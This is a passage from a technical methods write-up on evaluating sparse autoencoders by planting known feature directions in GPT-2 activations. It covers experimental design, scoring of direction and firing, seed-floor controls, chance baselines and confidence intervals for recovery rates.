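where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation's own entries, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the GPT-2 example $\sigma$ is about 2, so a planted vector of length 5 comes out with length 2.5. On an activation fifty times as long, it comes out with length 0.05. A fixed magnitude has become a variable one, and the feature has all but vanished from the longest activations. Very strong planted features also affect everything else at the same position. If $a$ equals the norm and $v$ is perpendicular to the activation, the sum is 1.41 times as long, and normalising it shrinks every natural feature there by 29%. That leaves a second trace of the planted feature, which the injection formula did not put there.

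The type of SAE matters for a similar reason. In a standard encoder, planting $a v$ raises the pre-ReLU value of latent $i$ by $a\,(w_i \cdot v)$, regardless of the norm of $x$. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that latents in standard SAEs consequently respond to a token's norm as well as its direction, and proposes scoring by cosine similarity instead. With a cosine-similarity encoder, the same planted vector has less effect on an activation with a large norm than on one with a small norm.

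Some pipelines also discard activations with extreme norms. The Qwen Scope team did this for its published SAEs but did not specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm when they evaluated those SAEs, and each removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested. The tester should apply any such filter before planting, because filtering afterward may preferentially remove the positions with the strongest planted features.

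### Timing and strength

In the simplest design, $z_t$ is an independent coin toss at every position, regardless of the text. This is unrealistic, but it keeps the known answer clean, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the tester averages the activations at the $N$ positions where the feature fires and subtracts the overall average. The result is $a v$ plus an error of typical length

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{N}},$$

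where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance. With the GPT-2 figures and 1,000 firings, the error has length 0.9, compared with 5 for the planted vector. The average difference points almost exactly along $v$.

If the feature instead fires throughout ten whole documents, their subject matter does not average out nearly as well, even with the same 1,000 firings. If it fires only on one topic, the topic's direction remains in the average however many firings there are. Xenos and colleagues produced this effect on real activations. They took ten concepts and built a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one of five topic clusters. A direction computed from differences of averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score for steering the model fell by 46%. This is probably the closest published precedent for planting a topic, although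 they did it by choosing the text and did not add a vector.

Tying $z_t$ to a particular token is the extreme case, because the planted direction then always appears with that token's own features. A compromise is to use the timing of a real latent. Lee and colleagues did this in their controls by keeping the positions and strengths of one latent and substituting the decoder direction of another. The planted feature then has realistic clustering and the same firing rate as the latent that supplied the timing.

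A planted feature's strength can be fixed or variable. In their simulations, Korznikov and colleagues choose at random whether a feature fires, then draw its strength from a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.25. If 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, 95% of firings have between 0.61 and 1.63 times the median strength. The same method works on real activations, with $z_t$ equal to the drawn strength rather than 1. A fixed strength is the better starting point because every firing is then equally difficult, and a low recovery rate can't be due to a tail of weak firings.

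### How many features fit into one background

Planting one feature per decomposition is wasteful, since each one requires a full training run. But every additional feature changes the background in which the others have to be found. If the tester plants $K$ features with perpendicular directions and independent timing, they add a total variance of about

$$K p\, a^2.$$

In GPT-2's early layer, a hundred features with $p = 0.001$ and $a = 5$ add 2.5 to a total variance of 800, or 0.3%. At $p = 0.01$ and $a = 20$, they would add 400, making a third of the resulting variance artificial. Planted features also occupy latents. A hundred would take up about 3% of an SAE with 3,072 latents, which seems tolerable, but a thousand would take up a third. As a rule of thumb, the added variance should stay below 1% of the total, and the number of planted features below a few per cent of the latents. These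 limits come from arithmetic, and no experiment on real activations has checked them.

The tester can at least measure whether the bulk of the background has moved. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) compares the leading principal components of a model's activations with and without an added vector, checking whether they span the same subspace and how much variance they capture. At the latest injection points, the subspaces agreed less well but the captured variance changed comparatively little, so both are worth checking. Neither measurement would detect much of the change in low-variance directions, where a random $v$ mostly lies.

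### Stored activations or a live network

The tester can add the vector to saved activations or add it while the network is running. Both methods give the same numbers if the tester records activations at the point where the vector is injected. They differ if the tester injects the vector at one layer and records at a later one, because the layers in between then process the planted vector.

With the live method, the tester no longer knows the answer exactly, although the method is closer to Kepler's, where the team added transits to the earliest available data. Attention can carry traces of the vector to later tokens, where $z_t$ is 0, and the direction can change on the way. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an injected vector through a language model and found that its projection onto the original direction decayed exponentially over subsequent layers. The perturbed activations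 also became more similar to the unperturbed ones. Dilution alone could explain the growing similarity, because every layer adds material to the residual stream, but it wouldn't shrink the projection. A tester who injects live should run the network with and without the vector and record the difference in activations at the later layer.

Stored activations are better for a first test because they let the tester check a narrower question, whether a decomposition can find a direction that is certainly there. Live injection is suited to studying what the network itself does with an artificial feature, and there is separate evidence on that question.

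### How networks respond to artificial activations

Much of this evidence dates from 2024 and concerns GPT-2 small. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated real activations at an early layer towards random directions and measured the change in the model's output. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They found no such plateau around artificial points drawn from a normal distribution. They also reported that the model was more sensitive to pushes towards another real activation than to pushes in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this last result, because follow-up work suggested that a poor baseline might explain much of the difference. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions*, described the plateaus as regions of activation space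 that produce very similar outputs.

The planted feature from the magnitude table has length 5. Adding it at a right angle to an activation of length 56 rotates the activation by about 5°, which is well inside the plateau. The tester would need a vector of length 47 to reach 40°. So a feature that stands 4.9 standard deviations above the background, and should be easy to detect statistically, may have hardly any effect on what the network does.

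Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether activations assembled from SAE latents behave like real ones. They pushed real activations towards various targets in steps of length 0.5 and noted where the model's final-layer activation changed fastest. This happened after an average of 41 steps for real targets, 52 for random points with the same mean and covariance, and 50 for targets made by swapping each active latent for another with a similar firing rate. When the researchers also reproduced the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others, the average fell to 43, close to that for real targets. This was partly because those targets were nearer to the starting point, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers measured progress as a fraction of the distance. Neither kind of assembled activation had the broad plateau of a real one. Adding one vector to a real activation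 is a much smaller intervention than building an activation from scratch, but the result is still relevant, because real features occur in combinations with a particular geometry and a planted feature with random direction and timing does not fit those combinations.

More recent work has extended these findings to larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, found almost identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 without its usual normalisation layers, so plateaus don't require those layers. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measured how far one must rotate an activation along each of two directions, or along a mixture of them, before later layers respond. If only the size of the push mattered, the thresholds would trace an ellipse, which has an exponent of 2. Higher exponents mean that the model responds more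 readily to the pure directions than to mixtures. The average exponent was 2.42 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as "he" against "she", and 2.28 for the most active SAE latents, but only 2.03 for random directions. The result for contrasting prompts held in six families of models. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also observed separate basins along meaningful steering directions, and found that steering moves activations between them.

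A random planted direction therefore poorly imitates a feature's effect on the network. This is a serious objection to live injection with random directions. It matters less for stored activations, because training an SAE only to reconstruct them doesn't involve what later layers would have done.

### A worked design

The following design is small enough for one research group to run, and no one has yet published results from it. Most of its settings come from Delisle and Tan, who trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents, 64 active at a time, on five million activations from the middle of GPT-2. At four bytes per number, the activations take about 15 gigabytes, so the tester can store them once and add the planted vectors during training. Before planting, the tester removes the component along the dominant direction. The unit of magnitude, $s$, is the root mean square of the per-dimension standard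 deviations of what remains.

The grid has four firing rates and four magnitudes. The lowest rate produces 50 firings in the whole training set, and the highest produces 50,000. Training draws 20,000 batches of 4,096 activations, so each activation appears about 16 times. At the lowest rate, only about one batch in 25 contains a given feature, and these batches all draw on the same 50 examples of it.

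Some cells of the grid may contain too little data for any method. The averaging calculation gives a useful reference point, namely how well someone who knew the firing positions could estimate $v$. The expected cosine similarity is roughly

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + 768/N}},$$

where $m$ is the magnitude in units of $s$ and $N$ is the number of firings:

| Firing rate | Expected firings | $a = 1s$ | $a = 2s$ | $a = 4s$ | $a = 8s$ |
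|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Misses in the bottom right of this table result from a flaw in the SAE, because the data there determine the feature's direction almost perfectly. Misses in the top left don't necessarily indicate a flaw in the SAE.

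In each training run, the tester plants 80 features, five per cell, in uniformly random directions made perpendicular to one another. Together they add about 0.6% to the variance. On average, 0.2 of them are active at any position, compared with 64 of the SAE's latents. Twenty runs with fresh directions, positions and random starts give 100 directions per cell, for a standard error of at most five percentage points. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because features in the same run share an SAE, so the tester should estimate it by resampling whole runs.

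As a control, the tester trains five more SAEs from different random starts on activations with nothing planted, and compares all 1,600 planted directions with the latents of these SAEs under the same matching rule. Uniformly random directions should have no matches. The tester can then repeat the experiment with decoder directions from a separate SAE, but the control is essential in that case. Going by the agreement that Delisle and Tan found between runs, about half of those directions would have a match even without planting, so a recovery rate of 50% could mean that the planting had no effect.

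## Fitting the decomposition and deciding whether the feature was found

After planting features, the tester can apply a decomposition in two ways. In a fixed test, the tester runs an SAE already trained on ordinary activations on the altered ones, without changing its parameters, to measure how its existing latents respond to a new direction. In a refitted test, the tester trains a new SAE on the altered activations to measure whether the SAE learns the planted direction. A recovery rate should therefore come from refitted tests.

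### What a fixed SAE does with a new direction

A fixed test on a random direction will nearly always produce a miss, so a miss is not evidence of how well the SAE was trained. In 768 dimensions, if the encoder vectors have length 1, the dot product $w_i \cdot v$ is typically about 0.036 in size, so a planted vector of length 5 moves the pre-ReLU value of a typical latent by only about 0.18. The reconstruction hardly changes either. If the same 64 latents stay active, it can change only within the span of their decoder directions, which contains on average 64/768, or 8%, of a random direction's squared length. The other 92% ends up in the reconstruction error.

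The fixed test is more useful for directions that the SAE might already contain, such as decoder directions from another SAE. But it can also describe a direction wrongly, as researchers found when they used SAEs to interpret steering vectors. In 2024 Conmy and Nanda had mixed results with GPT-2 XL. A single anger latent steered the model better than the original anger vector. For a wedding vector, the SAE's reconstruction steered slightly worse than the original, and a selection of the obviously relevant latents steered much worse.

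Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two causes of such failures. They computed a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, by averaging the differences between activations on 340 pairs of prompts. They then passed it through a published SAE for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The strongest latent had an activation of 95.04, compared with 89.06 when the input was a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest latents were also the same for both inputs, so the decomposition mostly reflected the encoder's bias terms.

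This happens because ordinary activations share a large constant component, and the encoder's biases are set to cancel it. The strongest latent, for example, has a bias of 86.20. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the subtraction removes the constant component and leaves nothing to offset the biases. Scaling the vector to a normal length doesn't restore that component. An injection test avoids this problem as long as the tester adds $v$ to a complete activation and never encodes $v$ alone.

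The second cause does affect injection tests. Latents cannot take negative values, so an SAE cannot directly represent a vector pointing away from a latent. Mayne and colleagues found a latent that fired on prompts showing the opposite of corrigibility. The steering vector pointed away from this latent, so its activation was zero. A second latent, which had a cosine similarity of −0.82 to the first, then fired even though it had little to do with either kind of prompt. They propose passing both original activations through the SAE and subtracting the results. A tester can similarly encode each activation with and without the planted vector to detect both decreases and increases in latent activations.

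An SAE may also have a suitable decoder direction that its encoder fails to use. In the same set of notes as Conmy and Nanda, Lewis Smith describes a way to check this by discarding the encoder and searching for the best sparse combination of decoder directions for each activation. If this search uses a direction close to $v$ and the encoder does not, the encoder caused the failure.

### The seed floor

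Refitting creates a different problem, because training a new SAE changes many latents unrelated to the planted feature. The clearest evidence comes from a study of real activations, *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026), which tested how much stored activations can be compressed before SAEs trained on them come out differently. Yeung trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, 32 active at a time, on 20 million activations from GPT-2 small. A latent that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens counted as retained if its activations on held-out text correlated above 0.9 with those of some latent in the second SAE.

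| Difference between the two training runs | Latents retained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One stored number changed by the smallest possible step | 99.98% |
| 77 numbers changed by the smallest possible step | 69.9% |
| 15,335 numbers (a millionth of the data) changed by the smallest possible step | 70.5% |
| Every number rounded to 16 bits | 60.6% |
| Different random seed | 23.0% |

The last row is the seed floor. Yeung's seed controls both the SAE's starting values and the order of the data, but changing only the starting values gave nearly the same figure, 23.3%. On the 16-bit data, the fixed SAE's latent activations had an average correlation of 0.99997 with the original ones, so a test using the fixed SAE would not have detected the disruption.

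Training amplifies tiny differences, especially early ones. When Yeung slightly disturbed only the first batch, 64.7% of latents were retained, compared with 99.9% when the same disturbance came halfway through. This probably explains much of the gap between changing one number and changing 77, since the single change had its lasting effect late in training. Most of the lost latents had shifted rather than disappeared. With a millionth of the data changed, lowering the required correlation from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the share retained from 70.5% to 89.8%. It also raised the seed floor from 23.0% to 59.4%.

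Other setups give very different floors. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and matched latents between runs when their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many latents appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between. Delisle and Tan's figure at the same threshold was 44–68%. Yeung's SAEs reached only 30.6% under a similar but stricter criterion that also takes the encoder into account. Training length is one likely reason for the differences, since Yeung's floor rose from 23.0% to 42.3% with ten times as much training. Yeung's floor fell to 14.7% when 64 latents could be active instead of 32. A tester therefore has to measure the floor with the settings used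 in the test.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, the latents that rarely reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. As a group, however, they spanned much the same subspace in every run. An SAE may therefore represent the part of activation space that contains a feature without having a single latent that matches the feature.

### Comparing runs with and without planting

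In the GPT-2 design described earlier, a feature with a firing rate of 0.001 alters 5,000 of the five million activations, or a thousandth of all the numbers in the data. That share is a thousand times larger than the one that changed 30% of Yeung's latents. Planting the feature would probably change many latents even if the feature were far too weak for the SAE to learn. The tester therefore can't assume that a latent belongs to the planted feature just because it appears only in the planted run. Using the same random seed doesn't solve this, because the two runs still diverge.

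To decide whether the SAE found the planted feature, the tester should check only whether any latent matches it, and run the same check on SAEs trained without planting. Testing whether planting also displaced some of the background's own features requires comparing its effect with those of a trivial change to the data and a change of seed. If 65% of latents survive planting, 70% survive a trivial change and 23% survive a new seed, there is little sign that planting displaced anything. Yeung warns against subtracting the share of latents lost in one comparison from the share lost in another, since the effects need not be additive.

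Whether training finds a planted feature can depend on the seed. Following Gerasimov and colleagues, the tester can train several SAEs on the same planted data with different seeds and count how many find each feature. A single run can't distinguish a feature that 19 of 20 runs find from one that 10 of 20 find. Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so the GPT-2 design measures only the average recovery rate.

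### Scoring the direction

The simplest score is the one already used for a single planted direction, its largest cosine similarity with any decoder direction,

$$s(v) = \max_i \; d_i \cdot v,$$

with all vectors scaled to length 1. Korznikov and colleagues use this score in their simulations. A threshold of 0.8 means that at least 64% of the decoder direction's squared length lies along $v$, while a threshold of 0.7 requires 49% and a threshold of 0.9 requires 81%. None of these values has a special justification, so a report should show how the recovery rate changes with the threshold.

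For an SAE, the tester should keep the sign of the cosine. A latent can only add a positive multiple of its direction, so a latent pointing along $-v$ cannot represent a feature that adds $v$. The sign of a PCA or ICA component is arbitrary, so for these methods the tester should use the absolute value of the cosine.

When there are several planted features, two of them could match the same latent. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each planted feature with a different latent so that the total similarity is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm can do this efficiently. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, one-to-one matching isn't needed if the planted directions are perpendicular, because the squares of a latent's cosine similarities with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and two similarities of 0.8 would give 1.28. Two planted features can share a latent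 if their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.28 or more, because a latent halfway between them then has a similarity of at least 0.8 with both.

The average similarity under one-to-one matching is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For $K$ planted features it is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| v_k \cdot d_{\pi(k)} \right|,$$

where $\pi$ assigns a different latent to each feature. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took the measure from research on ICA. They also apply it to pairs of SAEs trained from different seeds, and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model's activations.

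MCC is a poor substitute for a recovery rate because it is an average. If half the planted features have a match at 1.00 and the rest at 0.15, the MCC is 0.575 and the recovery rate at a threshold of 0.8 is 50%. If every feature has a match at 0.575, the MCC is the same but the recovery rate is zero. The term MCC is also used for different measures. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to work from 2016 that correlated true signals with estimated ones across samples, whereas Song and colleagues and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses MCC for "mean coefficient correlation", the correlation between the activations of matched latents.

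### Scoring the firing

A useful latent should also fire at the right positions. Let $TP$ be the number of positions where both the latent and the planted feature are active, $FP$ the number where only the latent is, and $FN$ the number where only the planted feature is. Precision, $TP/(TP+FP)$, is the share of the latent's firings that are correct. Recall, $TP/(TP+FN)$, is the share of planted firings that it catches. The F1 score combines them:

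$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

If the feature fires at 5,000 positions and a latent fires at 4,500 of these and 1,500 others, the latent's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 score is 0.82. The score should come from held-out activations with newly drawn firing positions, because an SAE that has seen the same 50 examples many times may have learned their peculiarities.

For a rare feature, a latent with exactly the right direction can still have a low F1. Suppose the background is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. The best possible latent reads the activation along $v$ and fires above some threshold. If the planted feature has a firing rate of 0.001 and a magnitude of $4s$, a latent with a threshold of $2s$ catches 98% of the planted firings. But it also fires at 2.3% of all other positions, which are so numerous that only about 4%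 of its firings are correct. Even the best threshold, around $3.6s$, gives an F1 of only about 0.72. The best possible F1 is about 0.13 at a magnitude of $2s$ and almost 1 at $8s$.

In the GPT-2 design, 5,000 firings at a magnitude of $2s$ are enough to estimate the direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98 if the tester knows their positions. So a planted feature's direction can be easy to estimate even when most of its firings are impossible to identify. The tester should calculate the best attainable F1 for each combination of rate and magnitude and judge the SAE against that rather than 1.

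### When direction and firing disagree

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether two latents have the same direction is independent of whether they fire together, even when the SAEs reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Two latents with identical directions can never fire together, as happens when each handles a different half of a feature's occurrences, and two that fire in exact proportion to each other can have perpendicular directions.

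Shuffling the rows of an SAE's decoder has a similar effect. The set of decoder directions stays the same, so the largest cosine with $v$ does too, but each direction is now paired with the wrong encoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a shuffled SAE among its controls, along with a perfect SAE built from the true directions and strengths. Both are an easy way to check the scoring software for an injection test. The perfect SAE must score 1 on direction and firing, and the shuffled one should fail on firing.

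Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for this disagreement in unmodified SAEs. Using fully simulated data, Bal had a small network compress 32 features into eight dimensions, and it kept 22. Bal then trained two SAEs with 128 latents each on the compressed activations and counted a feature as recovered if a decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The better SAE, with four latents active at a time, recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent never fired in 500 samples that contained the feature. The worse SAE, with 13 latents active at a time, recovered 18 features, and for three of them the matching latent never fired.

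The paper's abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features have a latent that never fires, but most of the features counted in that figure were not recovered. The figure comes from an earlier run of the worse SAE, in which 17 of the 22 best matches never fired. Only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold.

All five silent matches in the later run occurred because the network had stored two features in opposite directions along one axis and the SAE had learned a single latent for that axis. In one pair, the latent fired every time for the first feature and never for the second, although its absolute cosine with the second was 0.9997. Keeping the sign of the cosine would have ruled out all five matches, but it would not catch every silent latent. Bal also describes a latent with a cosine of 0.924 that repeatedly fell just short of the 13 active places, so whether it ever fired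 depended on tiny rounding differences between computers.

Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Seven had a matching decoder direction at a much lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the matching latents never fired. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, and the concept directions were estimates. In an injection test, the direction and firing positions are both known, so the tester can require the same latent to match both.

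### What chance alone would produce

An SAE with thousands of latents will contain some direction that is a little closer to $v$ than most. To see how close, take $m$ random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. The cosine between $v$ and one of them has mean zero and variance $1/d$. For large $d$ it approximately follows a bell curve, so the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-d t^2/2}$. The expected number of vectors above $t$ is then about $m\,e^{-d t^2/2}$. The best match should lie near the value of $t$ at which this number is 1:

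$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}.$$

With $m = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, this gives 0.16. The approximation omits a factor that would lower the result to about 0.15 for absolute cosines. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has the same $m$ and $d$, and its directions are random apart from a small adjustment to reduce overlap. Their absolute cosine with their nearest neighbour also averages about 0.15.

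Adding latents raises the chance level slowly, because the formula depends on the logarithm of $m$. Even a million random directions would give only 0.19. The number of dimensions matters more. If the latents and the planted directions all lay within the same 77 dimensions, the formula would give 0.50 for 16,384 latents. Learned directions and covariance-matched planted directions both tend to follow the structure of the background, so the formula for 768 dimensions may understate the chance level.

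The tester should therefore also use the controls trained without planting to measure the chance level. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) makes a related correction for SAEs trained on image models, subtracting the score of an untrained SAE because larger SAEs offer more candidates for a lucky match. A trained control is stricter, since it also detects planted directions that resemble a natural feature. It can also catch a programming error in which the same random seed generates both the planted directions and the SAE's starting directions. The two sets may then coincide, and the matches could persist through training, since Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting values. A control that uses the same seed would show those matches without any planting.

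One control may not be enough, because a natural feature can appear with one seed and not another. Five controls will all miss a natural feature near $v$ only 0.1% of the time if it appears in 75% of runs, but 33% of the time if it appears in 20% of runs. This risk matters mainly for decoder directions taken from another SAE. The same controls also give a baseline for F1. The tester runs them on a fixed set of held-out activations that contain the planted features and records the best F1 that any of their latents reaches by chance.

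### Found, split, merged or missed

A planted feature that fails the cosine threshold may still have left a clear trace in the SAE. Four outcomes cover most cases:

| Outcome | Largest cosine | Firing of the closest latent | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | above the threshold | precision and recall near the best attainable | no comparable match in the controls |
| Split | often above the threshold | high precision, low recall | a few latents together cover the planted firings |
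| Merged | intermediate | low precision, high recall | the latent also fires for something in the background |
| Missed | near the control level | both low | no small group of latents does better |

Precision and recall need separate columns because a split and a merger can have the same F1 score. If two latents both point along $v$ and split the feature's firings equally between them, each has a cosine of 1, a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. A test based only on cosines would count the feature as found.

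*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a merger in which one latent responds to two perpendicular features and a second latent never fires. The active latent's decoder direction lies halfway between the two features, so it has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If the features are equally common, the latent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for each, so F1 is again 0.67. The gradient is zero at this solution, so training can get stuck there although a better one exists. In an injection test, a merger usually involves one planted and one natural feature, and their overlap affects how likely the merger is.

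To detect a split, the tester can use the matching procedure of Klotz and colleagues. The tester first picks the latent whose firings best match the planted ones and removes the positions that this latent covers. The tester then picks the latent that best matches the remaining positions, and repeats this until the F1 score of the whole group stops improving. The controls need the same procedure, because a group of latents is more likely than a single latent to match by chance.

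A feature can also split by direction rather than by position. Suppose two latents always fire together and their decoder directions are perpendicular, each 45 degrees from $v$. Each direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with $v$, but their sum can reproduce $v$ exactly. The tester can check for this by finding the combination of a few decoder directions that best matches $v$, using only latents that fire at the planted positions. The number of directions must stay small because 768 linearly independent directions can reproduce any $v$.

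Splitting probably doesn't explain most misses, judging by results for natural features. Yeung tried to rebuild each lost latent from the four latents in the new SAE that correlated with it most closely. This worked for only 12–15% of lost latents in nearly every comparison, including the one that changed the seed.

Some features will fit none of the four descriptions, such as one with a cosine of 0.6 and mediocre precision and recall. The tester should count only the first outcome in the recovery rate and give the numbers for split and merged features separately. A latent that matches the feature's direction but never fires does not count as found.

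### The margin of error

If 12 of 20 planted features are found, the recovery rate is 60%, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If a method finds 12 of 20 injected features, the 95% Wilson interval for its true recovery rate runs from about 39% to 78%. For 60 of 100, the interval runs from 50% to 69%. Finding none of 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so it does not prove that the method cannot find such features.

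Differences between two settings are harder to establish. If 12 of 20 features are found at one magnitude and 8 of 20 at another, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Even with 100 features at each setting, the margin is about 14 points.

These margins are too narrow when features share an SAE. Suppose the 20 features come from four runs of five, and the outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, leaving the equivalent of about 11 independent features. The interval for a 60% recovery rate then widens to roughly 32–82%. Spreading a fixed number of planted features over many runs is therefore better, although each extra run requires training another SAE.

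## How firing rate and magnitude affect recovery by sparse autoencoders

No published experiment appears to plant directions in real activations and measure how their firing rate or magnitude affects how often an SAE recovers them. The closest work, by Giglemiani and colleagues, used artificial activations for GPT-2 but measured only the language model's response. The training objective, fully simulated data and a few indirect observations on real activations all suggest that strong, common features are easier to recover than weak, rare ones. The simulations also show that some SAEs miss features that are neither weak nor rare.

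### What one latent saves under the L1 penalty

An SAE trained with a penalty on the sum of its latent activations (an L1 penalty) allows a simple calculation of what a planted feature is worth. Suppose the feature adds a vector of length $a$ at a share $p$ of positions, and nothing else in the data has any component along its direction $v$. Without a latent for the feature, the SAE makes a squared error of $a^2$ each time it fires. With a latent that points along $v$ and takes the value $z$, the loss at those positions is

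$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, as long as $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The penalty thus makes the latent understate the feature by $\lambda/2$, an effect known as shrinkage. The remaining loss is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$, and subtracting it from $a^2$ leaves $(a - \lambda/2)^2$. Averaged over all positions, the gain from giving the feature its own latent is

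$$G = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

With $\lambda/2 = 1$, raising the magnitude from 3 to 5 increases the squared term from 4 to 16, which offsets a fourfold fall in firing rate. Magnitude matters even more for weak features, where doubling it from 1.5 to 3 multiplies the gain by 16. A feature with a magnitude below 1 produces no gain at any firing rate.

Templeton and colleagues rescaled their activations so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, which makes a typical entry about 1, and set $\lambda$ to 5. By the formula, a feature needs a magnitude above 2.5 in those units before a latent for it reduces the loss. A latent for a feature of magnitude 5 reduces the loss 25 times as much as a latent for a feature of magnitude 3 with the same firing rate. Both results are calculated from the training settings and have not been measured.

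If the strength varies between firings, the gain depends on the average of $(a - \lambda/2)^2$, counting firings below $\lambda/2$ as zero. With $\lambda/2 = 1$, a feature that fires at strength 1 half the time and 5 the other half has a gain of $8p$, compared with $4p$ for a feature that always fires at 3. The variable feature is therefore more likely to get a latent, but that latent would not activate on the weak half of the feature's firings.

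An SAE can fail to recover a feature even when the gain is close to 1. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on fully simulated data. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with strengths between 1 and 2, and most features fired on one input in 32. Plascencia's loss halves the squared error, so the shrinkage is $\lambda$ rather than $\lambda/2$. At the largest penalty, the shrinkage was 0.01, so an isolated feature would have kept at least 99% of its magnitude. In nine of the ten settings, the SAE also had one latent per feature.

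None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features. Depending on the setting, an average of 0% to 3.6% of the features had a matching latent at a cosine similarity of 0.95, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the true features. Doubling the number of training updates, which Plascencia tried in one setting, barely changed the median best cosine similarity (from 0.727 to 0.729).

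Plascencia lists crowding as one possible explanation, since up to eight features were active at once on average in only 64 dimensions, whereas the formula assumes an isolated feature. The size of the penalty also mattered. In one series of settings, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.003 increased the median best cosine from 0.47 to 0.73, but at 0.01 it fell to 0.58. A tester who uses an L1 SAE should therefore try several penalties before concluding that a feature is too weak or too rare.

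Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that, under an assumption about how feature directions overlap, an SAE with enough latents can recover every true feature in the limit where all features are extremely rare. Two features are then almost never active together. At higher firing rates, features that share dimensions can shrink in the SAE's output or vanish from it, even without an L1 penalty.

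A planted feature is therefore easier to separate when the features around it are rare, but its own rarity makes a latent for it less valuable. An injection test varies only the planted feature's firing rate, so it measures the second, harmful effect.

### Telling the feature from the background

Real activations also fluctuate along $v$ when the planted feature is absent. Let $y$ be the component of an activation along $v$, after subtracting the average. If no other latent accounts for this component, the L1 loss is smallest when the latent's value is

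$$z = \max\left(y - \frac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right).$$

The penalty therefore sets the latent's firing threshold as well as its shrinkage. Suppose the background along $v$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the planted feature fires at a rate of 0.001. The table below compares two magnitudes at two thresholds. Its last two columns show the reduction in loss, in units of $s^2$ per thousand activations, at the positions where the planted feature fires and at all other positions.

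| Magnitude | Threshold | Recall | Precision | Saved at planted firings | Saved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3s$ | $1.5s$ | 93% | 1.4% | 3.2 | 22.8 |
| $6s$ | $1.5s$ | 100% | 1.5% | 21 | 22.8 |
| $3s$ | $3.5s$ | 31% | 57% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| $6s$ | $3.5s$ | 99% | 81% | 7.2 | 0.03 |

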